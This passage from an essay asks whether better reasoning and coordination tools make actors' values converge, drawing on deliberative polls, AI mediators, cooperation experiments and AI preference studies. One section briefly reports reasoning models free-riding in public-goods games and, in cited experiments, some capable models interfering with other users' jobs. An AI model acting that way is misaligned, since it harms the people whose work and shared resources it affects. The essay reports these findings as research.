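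Even on Tarsney's definition, we can't rank every pair of options by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that fears a single disaster will choose the first option, but one that wants a single prize will choose the second, because the first would give it only an 11% chance of the prize. No ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices.

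The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would find this tempting, unless seeking it had serious downsides or life was already very good without it. Where many actors have similar strength and seizing power is risky, the general argument supports much weaker predictions. This makes ordinary forecasting tools somewhat less worrying, but it is a good reason to worry about a tool that would put one group far ahead of everyone else.

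### Does seeking power mean harming others?

People can want power without wanting to take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. In Tarsney's sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

Even then, most actors stop well short of destroying their rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may care at least a little about their people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about money. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Thorstad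 therefore separates three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. People often use arguments for the weakest claim as if they supported the strongest.

This criticism is fair, but it relies on scruples that a bad actor lacks. A cartel doesn't rob banks either, but mostly because it expects to be caught. So the case for peaceful convergence is strongest for actors who already care somewhat about others or whose rivals can retaliate.

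### Would fully rational people want the same things?

None of this changes actors' ultimate ends. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gives one of the best-known arguments that reasoning could change these too. He holds that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Fully rational people would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and would have reasoned well about their desires, partly by looking for general principles that make those desires fit together. Smith thinks that when we say there is a reason to keep promises, we mean a reason for anyone who has made one. This makes sense only if fully rational people would all end up wanting the same thing. He finds some support for this in how often moral arguments have won agreement over time.

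David Sobel replied in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) that Smith gives too little reason to expect convergence. People who start with different desires can each make them consistent and still end up far apart. They can also resolve the same inconsistency in different ways. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century accepted both slavery and the principle that all men are created equal. Abolitionists resolved the contradiction by rejecting slavery, and Senator John C. Calhoun by rejecting equality.

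Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses imaginary people whose values are perfectly consistent but very strange. One is a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He has made no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants, so it is hard to see what reasoning would change his mind. Street accepts that such a person would have reason to torture people, but thinks he would be very unlike any real human.

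Smith could answer that a mind like Caligula's must contain some hidden error. Even if that is true, it is little reassurance about current tools. Prediction markets cannot make anyone close to fully rational, and a small gain in rationality might improve a cruel ruler's plans long before it improved his aims.

### Agreement today and agreement later

A more practical argument for convergence is that people with very different worldviews already agree on a lot. Most of them value health, wealth and freedom, and over the past few centuries many societies have moved towards democracy and equal rights. But Forethought concludes that this trend probably wouldn't go far enough for most people to both understand what is good and want to promote it.

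Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on their value may still disagree about what they are for. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. But if technology could give each of them exactly the life they thought best, the first might choose pure bliss with hardly any wishes left, which the second might find worthless.

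People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and values that seem similar now may diverge with more of it. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres, but not after 100 miles. Better advice won't necessarily prevent this divergence, because people may ask only how to pursue the values they already have. Politicians, for example, tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and don't usually ask them whether it is wrong.

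Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it looks. We judge it by modern values, so it is not surprising that history seems to have moved in the right direction. Some of it also happened because mistreated people could protest, strike and organise, which animals such as chickens cannot do.

The essay then considers the nature of morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If believing a moral truth always motivates people to act on it, they may prefer not to learn it. If there are no such truths, people who begin with different values have no particular reason to end up with the same ones. Two people could both decide to produce as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which experiences are happiest.

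These are good arguments against expecting complete agreement, but the essay's question is whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could contain, which is a very high bar. A tool could do a great deal of good by producing much less agreement than that. Forethought itself points out that people with different ultimate values could list the improvements they want and find the same items near the top, such as curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Many of those improvements have yet to be made, so disagreement about the bottom of the list may not matter for a long time.

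### Suppressing moral change

Reasoning can't improve an actor's ends if the actor prevents them from changing. Bostrom thinks that agents will often do this, because an agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to achieve them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal isn't irrationally failing to pursue what it wants, because it no longer wants that goal. That may be right about the moment of change, but people plan ahead to protect what they care about. A vegetarian might reasonably turn down a job at a slaughterhouse for fear of getting used to killing animals.

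Sempere's worry about coordination tools was that they could help a whole society protect its values in this way, even from moral progress.

At present, opponents of a new moral movement often leave the work of suppressing it to each other. Suppose that 900 of a town's 1,000 residents want to end a campaign against factory farming. Boycotting the campaigners' shops would end it, but would cost the boycotters $9,000 in total. Ending the campaign is worth $20 to each of the 900, so none of them will pay much of that cost alone. With a tool for making pledges that take effect only if all 900 join, each can pay $10 and come out ahead. The 100 campaigners can use the same tool to keep the shops open, but they would have to pay $90 each to match the boycotters' $9,000.

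Better forecasts could make this worse. A majority that expects its grandchildren to reject its values has a reason to act while it can, just as a declining state does in Fearon's account of war.

Coordination tools also help reformers find each other, and some of the changes they seek deserve to fail. A society better at suppressing new movements in the 1920s might have stopped the Nazis. People who are wrong about morality usually think they are right, so they will use the tools as confidently as anyone else.

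Pressure can also change what people sincerely believe. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many people would call that an improvement, but similar pressure could have led people to abandon a better belief. Growing agreement is therefore weak evidence that a society has reasoned its way to better values, especially if that society has also become better at punishing dissent.

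## What happens to values and conduct when people reason better?

Gooen's hope that better reasoning brings actors' values closer together is partly a claim about psychology, so experiments can test it. Researchers have helped voters deliberate, corrected their factual errors, compared how more and less clever people play games, and let AI models reason at greater length. These studies measured different things, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing what they want or treating anyone better.

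### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, "America in One Room", was a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups with a trained moderator, questions experts with differing views, and fills in the same confidential questionnaire before and after. Participants don't have to reach a consensus. A comparison group of 844 voters answered the questions without taking part.

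*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports how Democrats' and Republicans' views on 47 proposals changed after deliberation. On 26 of the proposals, many Democrats and Republicans began at opposite extremes, and the parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of those 26. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for "baby bonds", which the government would buy for every newborn, fell from 62% to 21%. The gap widened slightly on a few proposals, including the Green New Deal. The comparison group's views hardly changed.

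People also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The rise was largest among people with the most extreme opinions, which is encouraging, though some of them had started so close to zero that their ratings had little room to fall.

Much of this looks like agreement about means. Democrats who turned against the more expensive proposals worried about the national debt, and some doubted that one minimum wage would suit every part of the country. They may have wanted to help poor people just as much as before. The poll didn't measure ultimate values, so it can't show whether those changed.

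Deliberation can make people more generous to those who are absent, but it doesn't always do so. Neither refugees nor newborns took part, and the participants became more sympathetic to refugees but less supportive of bonds for newborns.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that the changes in policy views had also largely faded ten months later, relative to the comparison group. Voting plans were a surprising exception. A year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the comparison group. The researchers think the weekend made people more politically engaged, since participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions. They found that uneven dropout couldn't explain the gap. Still, this would be an extraordinary effect for one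 weekend, and the finding should be replicated in another election before anyone relies on it.

### When deliberation moves people apart

A similar event in Philadelphia in June 2025 had 175 participants and a control group of 502. The table shows how support for five of the proposals changed, using figures from the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap before | Gap after |
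|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military support for Taiwan if China invades | 30% → 69% | 42% → 72% | 12 points | 3 points |
| Making sure that everyone who wants to vote can | 95% → 97% | 71% → 93% | 24 | 4 |
| Early voting in person | 80% → 86% | 43% → 57% | 37 | 29 |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 41% → 69% | 9% → 29% | 32 | 40 |
| Grants for rural hospitals to hire staff | 89% → 97% | 83% → 72% | 6 | 25 |

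Both parties moved in the same direction on visas but ended up further apart. They moved in opposite directions on hospital grants after hearing the same arguments. The individual figures are rough, because the 175 people were split between Democrats, Republicans and independents, but they are a reason not to treat convergence as the normal result of good discussion.

Convergence also isn't always an improvement. The two parties ended up nearly agreeing on defending Taiwan, which might deter a war or draw another country into one.

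### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, takes about 15 minutes per question and avoids the expense of flying hundreds of people to a hotel. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to simulate an election and pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

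*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in its title in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. A four-to-one split scores 60 points, and a three-to-two split scores 20. Across three sets of groups with 1,692 people in all, the average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person changing sides in about one discussion in five. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

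Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. So the convergence seems to have come from the mediation, not just from learning what other people thought. A human mediator may have the same effect, because opinions also converged in rounds where a human's statement beat the machine's.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. As in Dallas, some of the people who would benefit most from these policies weren't in the assembly.

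But the process also drew people towards the view most of their group already held. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26%. This happened even though the machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 36%, when minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. The machine also weighs only the opinions of participants. If four members of a gang want to rob a shop and the fifth has doubts, a good statement of common ground might reassure the fifth.

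People also dispute whether a system that aims for agreement supports deliberation at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe. He or she argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. This seems a fair criticism of the machine as a model of democracy, but it matters less for a negotiation, where the parties usually want an agreement.

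Other AI tools prepare people for discussion instead of writing their conclusions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy in 391 groups of three. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality than the video groups, which would put a typical chatbot group above about 62% of them. An AI scored the discussions, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them.

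The details of such conversations matter. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that defied expectations by speaking for the other party but agreeing with the user, or speaking for the user's own party but disagreeing. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that a dialogue's effect on attitudes towards opponents depended on its design, chiefly on which side of the argument it specified, and concluded that having an AI present is not enough.

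### People who learn the facts and keep their opinions

If disagreement came mostly from factual mistakes, correcting the mistakes should reduce it. During the French presidential campaign of 2017, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020), in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, tested this with 2,480 people from five regions where the far right was traditionally strong. They randomly divided them into four equal groups:

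- One group read misleading claims about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. Their intention to vote for Le Pen rose by 5 percentage points.
- Another read the same claims followed by the official figures. They learned the figures, and their intention to vote for Le Pen also rose by 5 points.
- A third read only the official figures. They learned them too, but were no less likely to vote for Le Pen.
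- The last group read nothing.

The researchers think the main reason for this is that any text about immigration, true or false, makes people think about the issue on which Le Pen campaigned. Distrust of the official figures doesn't explain it, because people believed them more than Le Pen's. Among people who had overestimated unemployment among immigrants, the correct figures alone raised support for Le Pen by 5 points, even though they showed that unemployment was lower than these people had thought.

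Americans' attitudes to immigration are similarly hard to change. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) describes seven experiments over 11 years in which some people saw the correct figure for immigrants' share of the US population. One of the three researchers explains on the politics site Good Authority that people in an earlier study thought this share was 28%, when it was 12%. Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018) quotes the researchers as saying that in one experiment people's estimates fell by 6 points, or by 11 if the researchers explicitly corrected them. Attitudes to immigration didn't consistently change.

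These experiments are weaker evidence against Gooen's hope than they may seem. Learning a fact can reduce people's disagreement only if the disagreement depends on that fact. Someone who opposes immigration because of its effect on wages has little reason to change their mind after learning that there are fewer immigrants than they thought. The participants in Dallas had a weekend to find the facts and arguments that mattered to them, and to hear from opponents who cared about different ones. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

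This matters for the design of epistemic tools because a website that publishes accurate forecasts is more like the corrections than the weekend in Dallas.

### Do skilled reasoners just defend their side better?

More worryingly, people may use better reasoning to protect what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary experiment, which in one version tested a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective at first because 223 is the biggest number.

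People who were good with numbers did better on this problem. Other participants saw the same kind of numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Here numerate people did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate Democrats and Republicans therefore disagreed with each other more than the least numerate did.

Kahan and colleagues' result may not be reliable. If it is, better analytical tools might make political conflicts worse. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested the idea again in a large US probability sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. It now seems more likely that skill with numbers neither causes this bias nor cures it. That is better news, but it doesn't help Gooen's argument, which needs skilled reasoners to be less partisan than other people.

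### Intelligence and cooperation

People can easily change their opinions, so experiments with real money are a better guide to conduct. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave people an intelligence test and then had higher and lower scorers play repeated games in separate groups. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma like the one the fishing companies faced.

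The two kinds of group began by cooperating about equally often. With experience, the higher scorers reached almost full cooperation, while cooperation among the lower scorers declined. When the researchers also compared groups by personality, agreeable and conscientious people cooperated more at first, but the difference didn't last, so in this game being good at working out the consequences mattered more in the long run than either trait.

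The effect was strong in games where a player had to weigh a gain now against a loss later, and much weaker in games without that trade-off. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), an earlier version of the research, also reports that the difference between the groups disappeared when each game was likely to end sooner. Intelligent players therefore weren't cooperating out of general goodwill, since that would have led them to keep cooperating in the shorter games too.

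This is the best experimental support for the idea that better reasoners find cooperation worthwhile, but it applies equally well to cartels. The skill that helped the students earn more together would also help sellers keep prices high. The experiment had no customers, so it could not measure that kind of harm.

### Does thinking make people less generous?

Other researchers have suggested that thinking harder makes people more selfish. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, had people decide how much money to put into a common pot that benefits the whole group. Those who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait at least that long. The researchers suggested that generosity is a habit from daily life, where it usually benefits the giver, and that reflection lets people notice when it doesn't.

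Twenty-one laboratories then repeated one of these experiments, and Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) combined the results in a *Registered Replication Report*. Across all participants, the hurried group gave 0.4 percentage points less than the other group, which is practically no difference. The hurried group gave 10 points more only when the analysis left out people who disobeyed the time limits, and about 66% of the hurried group had missed the deadline. If selfish or confused people tend to take longer, leaving out the slow ones makes the hurried group look generous even if hurrying changes nobody's behaviour.

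A later review of 82 experiments with 29,315 people, *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020), found that intuition slightly increased cooperation overall. There was no clear effect without the six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion instead of reason.

So stopping to think probably doesn't make a person much greedier or much kinder. This is consistent with the evidence that groups act more selfishly than individuals, because the people in these experiments each decided alone.

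### AI models with similar preferences

Researchers can also look for convergence in AI models, because they can ask thousands of questions of models with very different abilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving somebody's life, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had preferences that were more consistent and more similar to one another.

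This is doubtful evidence that intelligent minds discover the same values, because some of the preferences were ugly and the method is open to dispute. One model, for instance, appeared to value people's lives differently depending on their country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that surveys of models' values are unreliable, because small changes in the questions can change the results a lot. For example, a model that has to choose between two lives has no option to rate them equally.

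Even if the preferences are real, the models may share them because they were trained in similar ways. Developers train most large models on overlapping collections of internet text, and many then reward similar kinds of answers. Models can therefore agree on many things, including errors in the text they share. More capable models may simply have absorbed that text more thoroughly.

Language models seem to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reasoning towards the truth can't explain agreement on a mistake. A fair test of convergence would need capable models that had learned from very different texts, and human societies probably come closer to meeting that condition than today's models do.

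### AI models that think before they share

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the effect of extra reasoning can be tested fairly directly. Li and Shirado (2025) had models play games like the one with the common pot. Each model could keep 100 points or put them into a pool that doubled and was then shared equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length first, shared its points 96% of the time, compared with 20% for o1, which does. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in steps or reflect on its answer also made it share less. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

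*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a game where players could pay to punish those who contributed nothing. Several ordinary language models sustained cooperation, while reasoning models such as o1 often free-rode.

This appears to be the opposite of what Proto and colleagues found in people. The intelligent students learned that cooperating benefited them when they would meet again, but the reasoning models did worse together even in repeated games. This may be because developers had trained these models largely on mathematics and coding problems with a single right answer. A model may treat the game as an exam question, and the textbook answer in a one-off game is to keep the points.

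If so, the result has more to do with training than with reasoning. Both o1 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones differ greatly from each other. In the *Worse Together* experiments, some capable models interfered with other users' jobs but Opus 5 never did, so capability alone doesn't determine how models treat others.

### Has anyone tested actors with harmful aims?

Of the three kinds of convergence, agreement about means has the most support from human experiments, provided that people discuss the arguments behind their disagreement and don't just receive a corrected number. Even then, the agreement is uneven and may not last. Cooperation also has good support, but only where the players expect to meet again and gain from it. There is very little evidence that better reasoning changes what people ultimately want, but most of these experiments weren't designed to measure that, so they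 provide only weak evidence that it doesn't.

The participants were also mostly ordinary voters, students and paid volunteers. Nobody seems to have given a better forecasting or deliberation tool to some organisations that were harming people, withheld it from similar ones, and measured what happened to their victims. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically, because the tool might help the organisations do more harm.

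The closest evidence comes from programmes for young people at risk of committing crimes. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports two randomised trials in Chicago of Becoming a Man, a programme that gives teenage boys in poor neighbourhoods practice at stopping to think before they react. In one exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball from his partner. Most try to take it by force, and hardly any think of asking for it. The programme cut participants' arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50% while it was running. In a third trial, a similar programme in a juvenile detention centre cut returns to the centre by 21%.

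These large improvements in conduct are real evidence that better decisions can reduce harm to other people. But the programme seems to work by helping boys notice when an automatic reaction doesn't suit the situation, and many of them presumably already regretted their fights. The results may not extend to deliberate wrongdoing such as price-fixing, which a manager has usually had months to think about.

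## Can tools be built or distributed to favour good uses?

Nobody has shown that better tools reform harmful users, so builders have good reason to think about who will use their tools and for what. They can choose the users, design tools that are less useful for harm, give everyone access, or try to improve people's aims at the same time.

### Choosing the users

Vaintrob saw a clear case for improving decisions only at institutions whose aims are already good. This works best when the help is tailored to a single institution, such as reorganising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, so that its staff weigh the odds and stakes of each option more carefully. Harmful groups such as cartels can't easily put that kind of help to their own use, whereas they can read any published research on prediction markets.

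Drescher similarly wanted to market software mostly to charities, social enterprises, research institutes that work for the public good, and democratic governments. Drescher expected others to hear about it anyway and knew that some malevolent people work in these organisations, but thought the marketing might still shift power a little towards benevolent people.

A seller can go further and turn some customers away. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply for a tool, 50 of them harmful, and the seller's checks catch 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly reject 10% of the rest. The seller accepts 855 good organisations and 10 harmful ones, so the harmful share falls from 5% to about 1%. But rejected applicants can reapply under another name. If each harmful organisation applies up to five times, with an independent 20% chance of acceptance each time, about 34 of the 50 get in.

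Checks are also most likely to fail with organisations that work hard at looking altruistic, as FTX did. And if a democratic government buys the tool, whoever wins the next election inherits it.

Vaintrob suspected that the effects of targeted help are hardest to predict where they matter most. Suppose three companies sell competing meat substitutes, and one does much less environmental damage than the others. Helping that company outlast its rivals is fairly safe, because outsiders can compare the three, but the benefit is probably small. Helping one country gain power over another could matter enormously, but it is very hard to tell whether that would make the world better.

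### Tools that favour people who are right

Vaintrob thought that builders who can't choose their users should probably make "asymmetric weapons", which work better for good people than for bad people. The term comes from Scott Alexander's essay on persuasion, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. Logical debate is asymmetric because, in good conditions, people who are right can produce better evidence. Documentaries are symmetric, meaning they work equally well for good and bad people. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for.

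Those conditions are demanding. Both people must want to talk, respect each other, stick to the subject and have no audience to impress. Even then, they usually change their minds slowly and only in part. Alexander hopes that a small advantage for the side that is right will add up over many arguments. If that side has a 52% chance of winning each argument, independently of the others, it has about a 66% chance of winning most of 101 arguments and about a 90% chance of winning most of 1,001.

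One of his examples is a dispute over whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them cling to those beliefs more strongly. One pair of researchers had found that it did, and another pair had found the opposite. All four ran a larger study together instead of attacking each other, and checked the results independently. They found that corrections usually don't backfire.

A tool like this can be safe to give to both sides, and both may want it. Alexander imagines a psychiatrist whose patient, a powerful politician, believes their roles are reversed. Neither can force the other to take medicine, so they agree to both take it, each expecting it to cure the other. Similarly, two sides that are each sure they are right may both support a fair method of settling the question.

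An actor can have accurate beliefs and bad aims, so better decision-making tools don't necessarily favour good uses. ExxonMobil, for example, had accurate climate forecasts and still misled the public. Better forecasts would have hindered its campaign only if the public had seen and trusted them. An epistemic tool therefore favours honest actors mainly when it changes what other people believe. A public record of who predicted what favours them much more than a forecasting service for hedge funds does.

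A trainer at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, applied the idea to individuals in a comment on *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. The trainer said that a productivity trick helps people get more done, while a good reasoning technique helps them get more done when that is a good idea. This is less reassuring for bad actors, because they don't judge ideas by their effects on everyone. A cartel, for example, would presumably consider only its own interests.

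Many methods also favour people for reasons unrelated to truth. Long meetings favour people with free time, advertising favours people with money, and rules against showing emotion favour people who find it easy to stay calm. People tend to promote the methods that suit them, often without noticing. A deliberation system that seems fair to its designers may therefore mostly reward people who resemble them.

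Alexander later worried that debate can favour the wrong side. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), he suggests that on some questions the better arguments are harder and point the opposite way from the easy ones, so people who study the question a little more can end up further from the truth. He thinks, for example, that paying members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year would cost taxpayers about $2 each and pay for itself if it led to even slightly better decisions. But he expects he would lose that argument on television, because explaining it takes much longer than accusing someone of taking money from poor mothers to give to millionaires.

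A tool that gets more people arguing, without giving them more time or making them more careful, could therefore leave a society less well informed. Alexander's remedies include trying ideas on a small scale first and leaving unpopular opinions alone for a while in case better arguments for them turn up. A forecasting site could apply the second by keeping minority forecasts visible next to the average.

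### Commitments that need everyone's consent

The main danger with coordination tools is that they help people reach agreements that harm outsiders. Such agreements can be accurate and well reasoned, so a bias towards truth offers little protection. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for capabilities that favour cooperation over coercion, such as the ability to make multilateral commitments.

Suppose one of the two fishing companies could irrevocably commit to poisoning the lake unless the other handed over half its catch. The other company would probably comply. But if the only available tool required both companies to sign before it bound either, the first could still use it to offer a quota but not to make this threat, because the other would refuse to sign.

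This protects the two companies from each other, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Both could sign a promise to ruin any newcomer who tried to fish in the lake. The pledge that 900 residents used to crush a campaign by the other 100 was also a multilateral commitment. A stricter tool could require consent from everyone an agreement would harm, but then one person could block a good policy, and fish and future generations couldn't give it.

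### Forethought's coordination tools

In 2026 Forethought published sketches of six AI coordination tools. It called them "defense-favoured" to stress that it wanted careful projects, not just faster progress on all coordination tools.

| Tool | What it would do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview up to 300 people privately, summarise their views and revise a proposal until it has broad support | People could lie to the system or trick it to get their way |
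| Automated negotiation | Let each party's AI delegate bargain through a neutral mediator that keeps secrets | The parties could agree in secret to harm outsiders |
| Cheap arbitration | Settle disputes quickly, with humans available for appeals | Nobody can yet verify that such a system is neutral |
| Background networking | Search for people who would benefit from meeting each other | Governments could spy on users, or criminals could find partners |
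| Transparency for democratic oversight | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records, without publishing the records | False alarms could ruin an honest department's reputation |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that a party is keeping a deal without revealing its data | Conspirators could use it to check on each other |

Open facilitation is much less worrying than confidential negotiation. If everybody can read the summaries, a group that plans to harm someone leaves a record, and Forethought thinks the potential for misuse is low. A confidential mediator can find deals that nobody would dare to propose in public. Two governments could each tell it what they would accept and learn only whether a settlement was possible, but the three bakery owners could use it the same way to fix prices.

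Confidentiality doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose a hospital would pay up to $100 for a box of gloves, the supplier would accept as little as $80, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the figures they give it. If both tell the truth, the price is $90. If the hospital claims it would pay only $90, the price falls to $85. Forethought acknowledges that mathematical results rule out a mediator that removes every incentive to lie without losing many good deals, but it hopes for mediators that make lying rarely worthwhile.

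Openness isn't always safer, though. Cartels can use published prices to check on their members, and governments often have good reasons to hide the details of their weapons. If a networking tool lets everyone see what everyone else wants, a government can use it to search for dissidents, but if it keeps that information private, criminals can use it to find each other unnoticed. Forethought isn't sure how to resolve this tradeoff.

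Oversight tools are more promising because they mainly expose powerful institutions. Forethought's example is the UK Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people in a scandal over its Horizon computer system. Software that compared the Post Office's internal records with its public claims might have exposed the problem much sooner. But institutions may resist such checks, so a legislature might have to force them to share their records. An institution that expects a check can also falsify its records first.

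Forethought also describes "charter tech", software for finding weaknesses in constitutions, treaties and company rules. The same software could help a parliament close a loophole or a president find one to exploit. Wide access should help the defenders, because checking a proposed rule for a trap is often easier than designing a good trap. But a president needs only one open loophole, and closing it may take months of debate and a vote.

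Forethought expects some of these tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to coordinate against misuse. It names transparent facilitation and widely shared charter software as apparently safe choices. But it isn't yet confident which versions are best, and it hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. That caution seems right, since the same product can be safe or dangerous depending on who can see its results.

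### Making harmful agreements harder to keep

Buterin, who argues that partial coordination can be worse than none, also discusses ways to make collusion harder, such as the secret ballot, which stops people from proving how they voted. In the earlier example, a $3 bribe was enough to buy a vote worth about $2 to the voter. If nobody can check, the voter can take the $3 and vote against the policy anyway, so a buyer who realises this has no reason to pay.

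Another option is to reward people who betray a conspiracy. Each of the three bakery owners makes $70 a day from their price-fixing, or about $25,000 a year. If they expect it to last another four years, they each expect to make about $100,000 by keeping quiet. A reward of $150,000 for the first to confess, along with immunity from prosecution, would tempt all three. Each would also know that the others were tempted, which gives each a further reason to confess first.

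People can also leave a captured system and rebuild it. If attackers take over a blockchain, its other users can copy the software and the records, exclude the attackers and carry on. The prospect of this can deter an attack. Rebuilding works much less well outside software, because physical equipment such as a bakery's ovens can't be copied that way, and few citizens could set up a new country.

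These methods can also undermine useful cooperation. Secret police pay informers, and fear of betrayal can break up a group of dissidents as easily as a cartel. Secret voting in a legislature would make bribery harder, but citizens couldn't tell whether their representatives had kept their promises. The methods are therefore most useful where a court or constitution has already settled which agreements should fail.

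### Giving everybody access

Builders who can't keep a tool away from bad actors can try to give it to everyone those actors might harm. Easier coordination could help large groups more than small ones, because small groups with a lot at stake can often organise already, while large groups often can't when each member has little at stake.

If organising costs each participant $5 a day, the three bakery owners will pay it, because price-fixing earns them $70 each. Most of the 100 customers won't, because they lose only about $2.55 each on average. If a tool cuts the cost to $1, the customers can together spend $100 a day to prevent a loss of $255. They could, for instance, promise to buy from a new bakery that charges $5 a loaf. Some will be tempted to leave the work to others, but less so if the pledge takes effect only when nearly all of them join.

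Wide access to epistemic tools could also make it harder to mislead the public. Forethought imagines notes that flag misleading content anywhere online, software that highlights manipulative language, and an easy way to check how accurate someone's past claims have been.

In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), Rose Hadshar argues that people who understood their own interests could block several of the usual ways of dismantling a democracy. A president who wants extra powers may need to win a referendum, as in Venezuela, and a ruling party may need a majority to capture the legislature, as in Hungary. Voters who understood the consequences would be less likely to support either. Courts and legislatures also pay attention to public opinion, so they would be more likely to resist.

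Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately made the optimistic case, but also listed some limits. A leader may already be so strong that public opposition no longer matters, or may collude with powerful companies against the public. Most voters might also benefit from giving one person more power, for example if that person takes land from a minority and gives it to the majority.

Hadshar thinks some of these tools could do a lot of good even if only journalists, lawyers, academics or a few important officials adopted them. That makes the plan more practical, but it also brings back the problem of choosing users, because a small elite with much better information than everyone else could either protect the public or exploit it.

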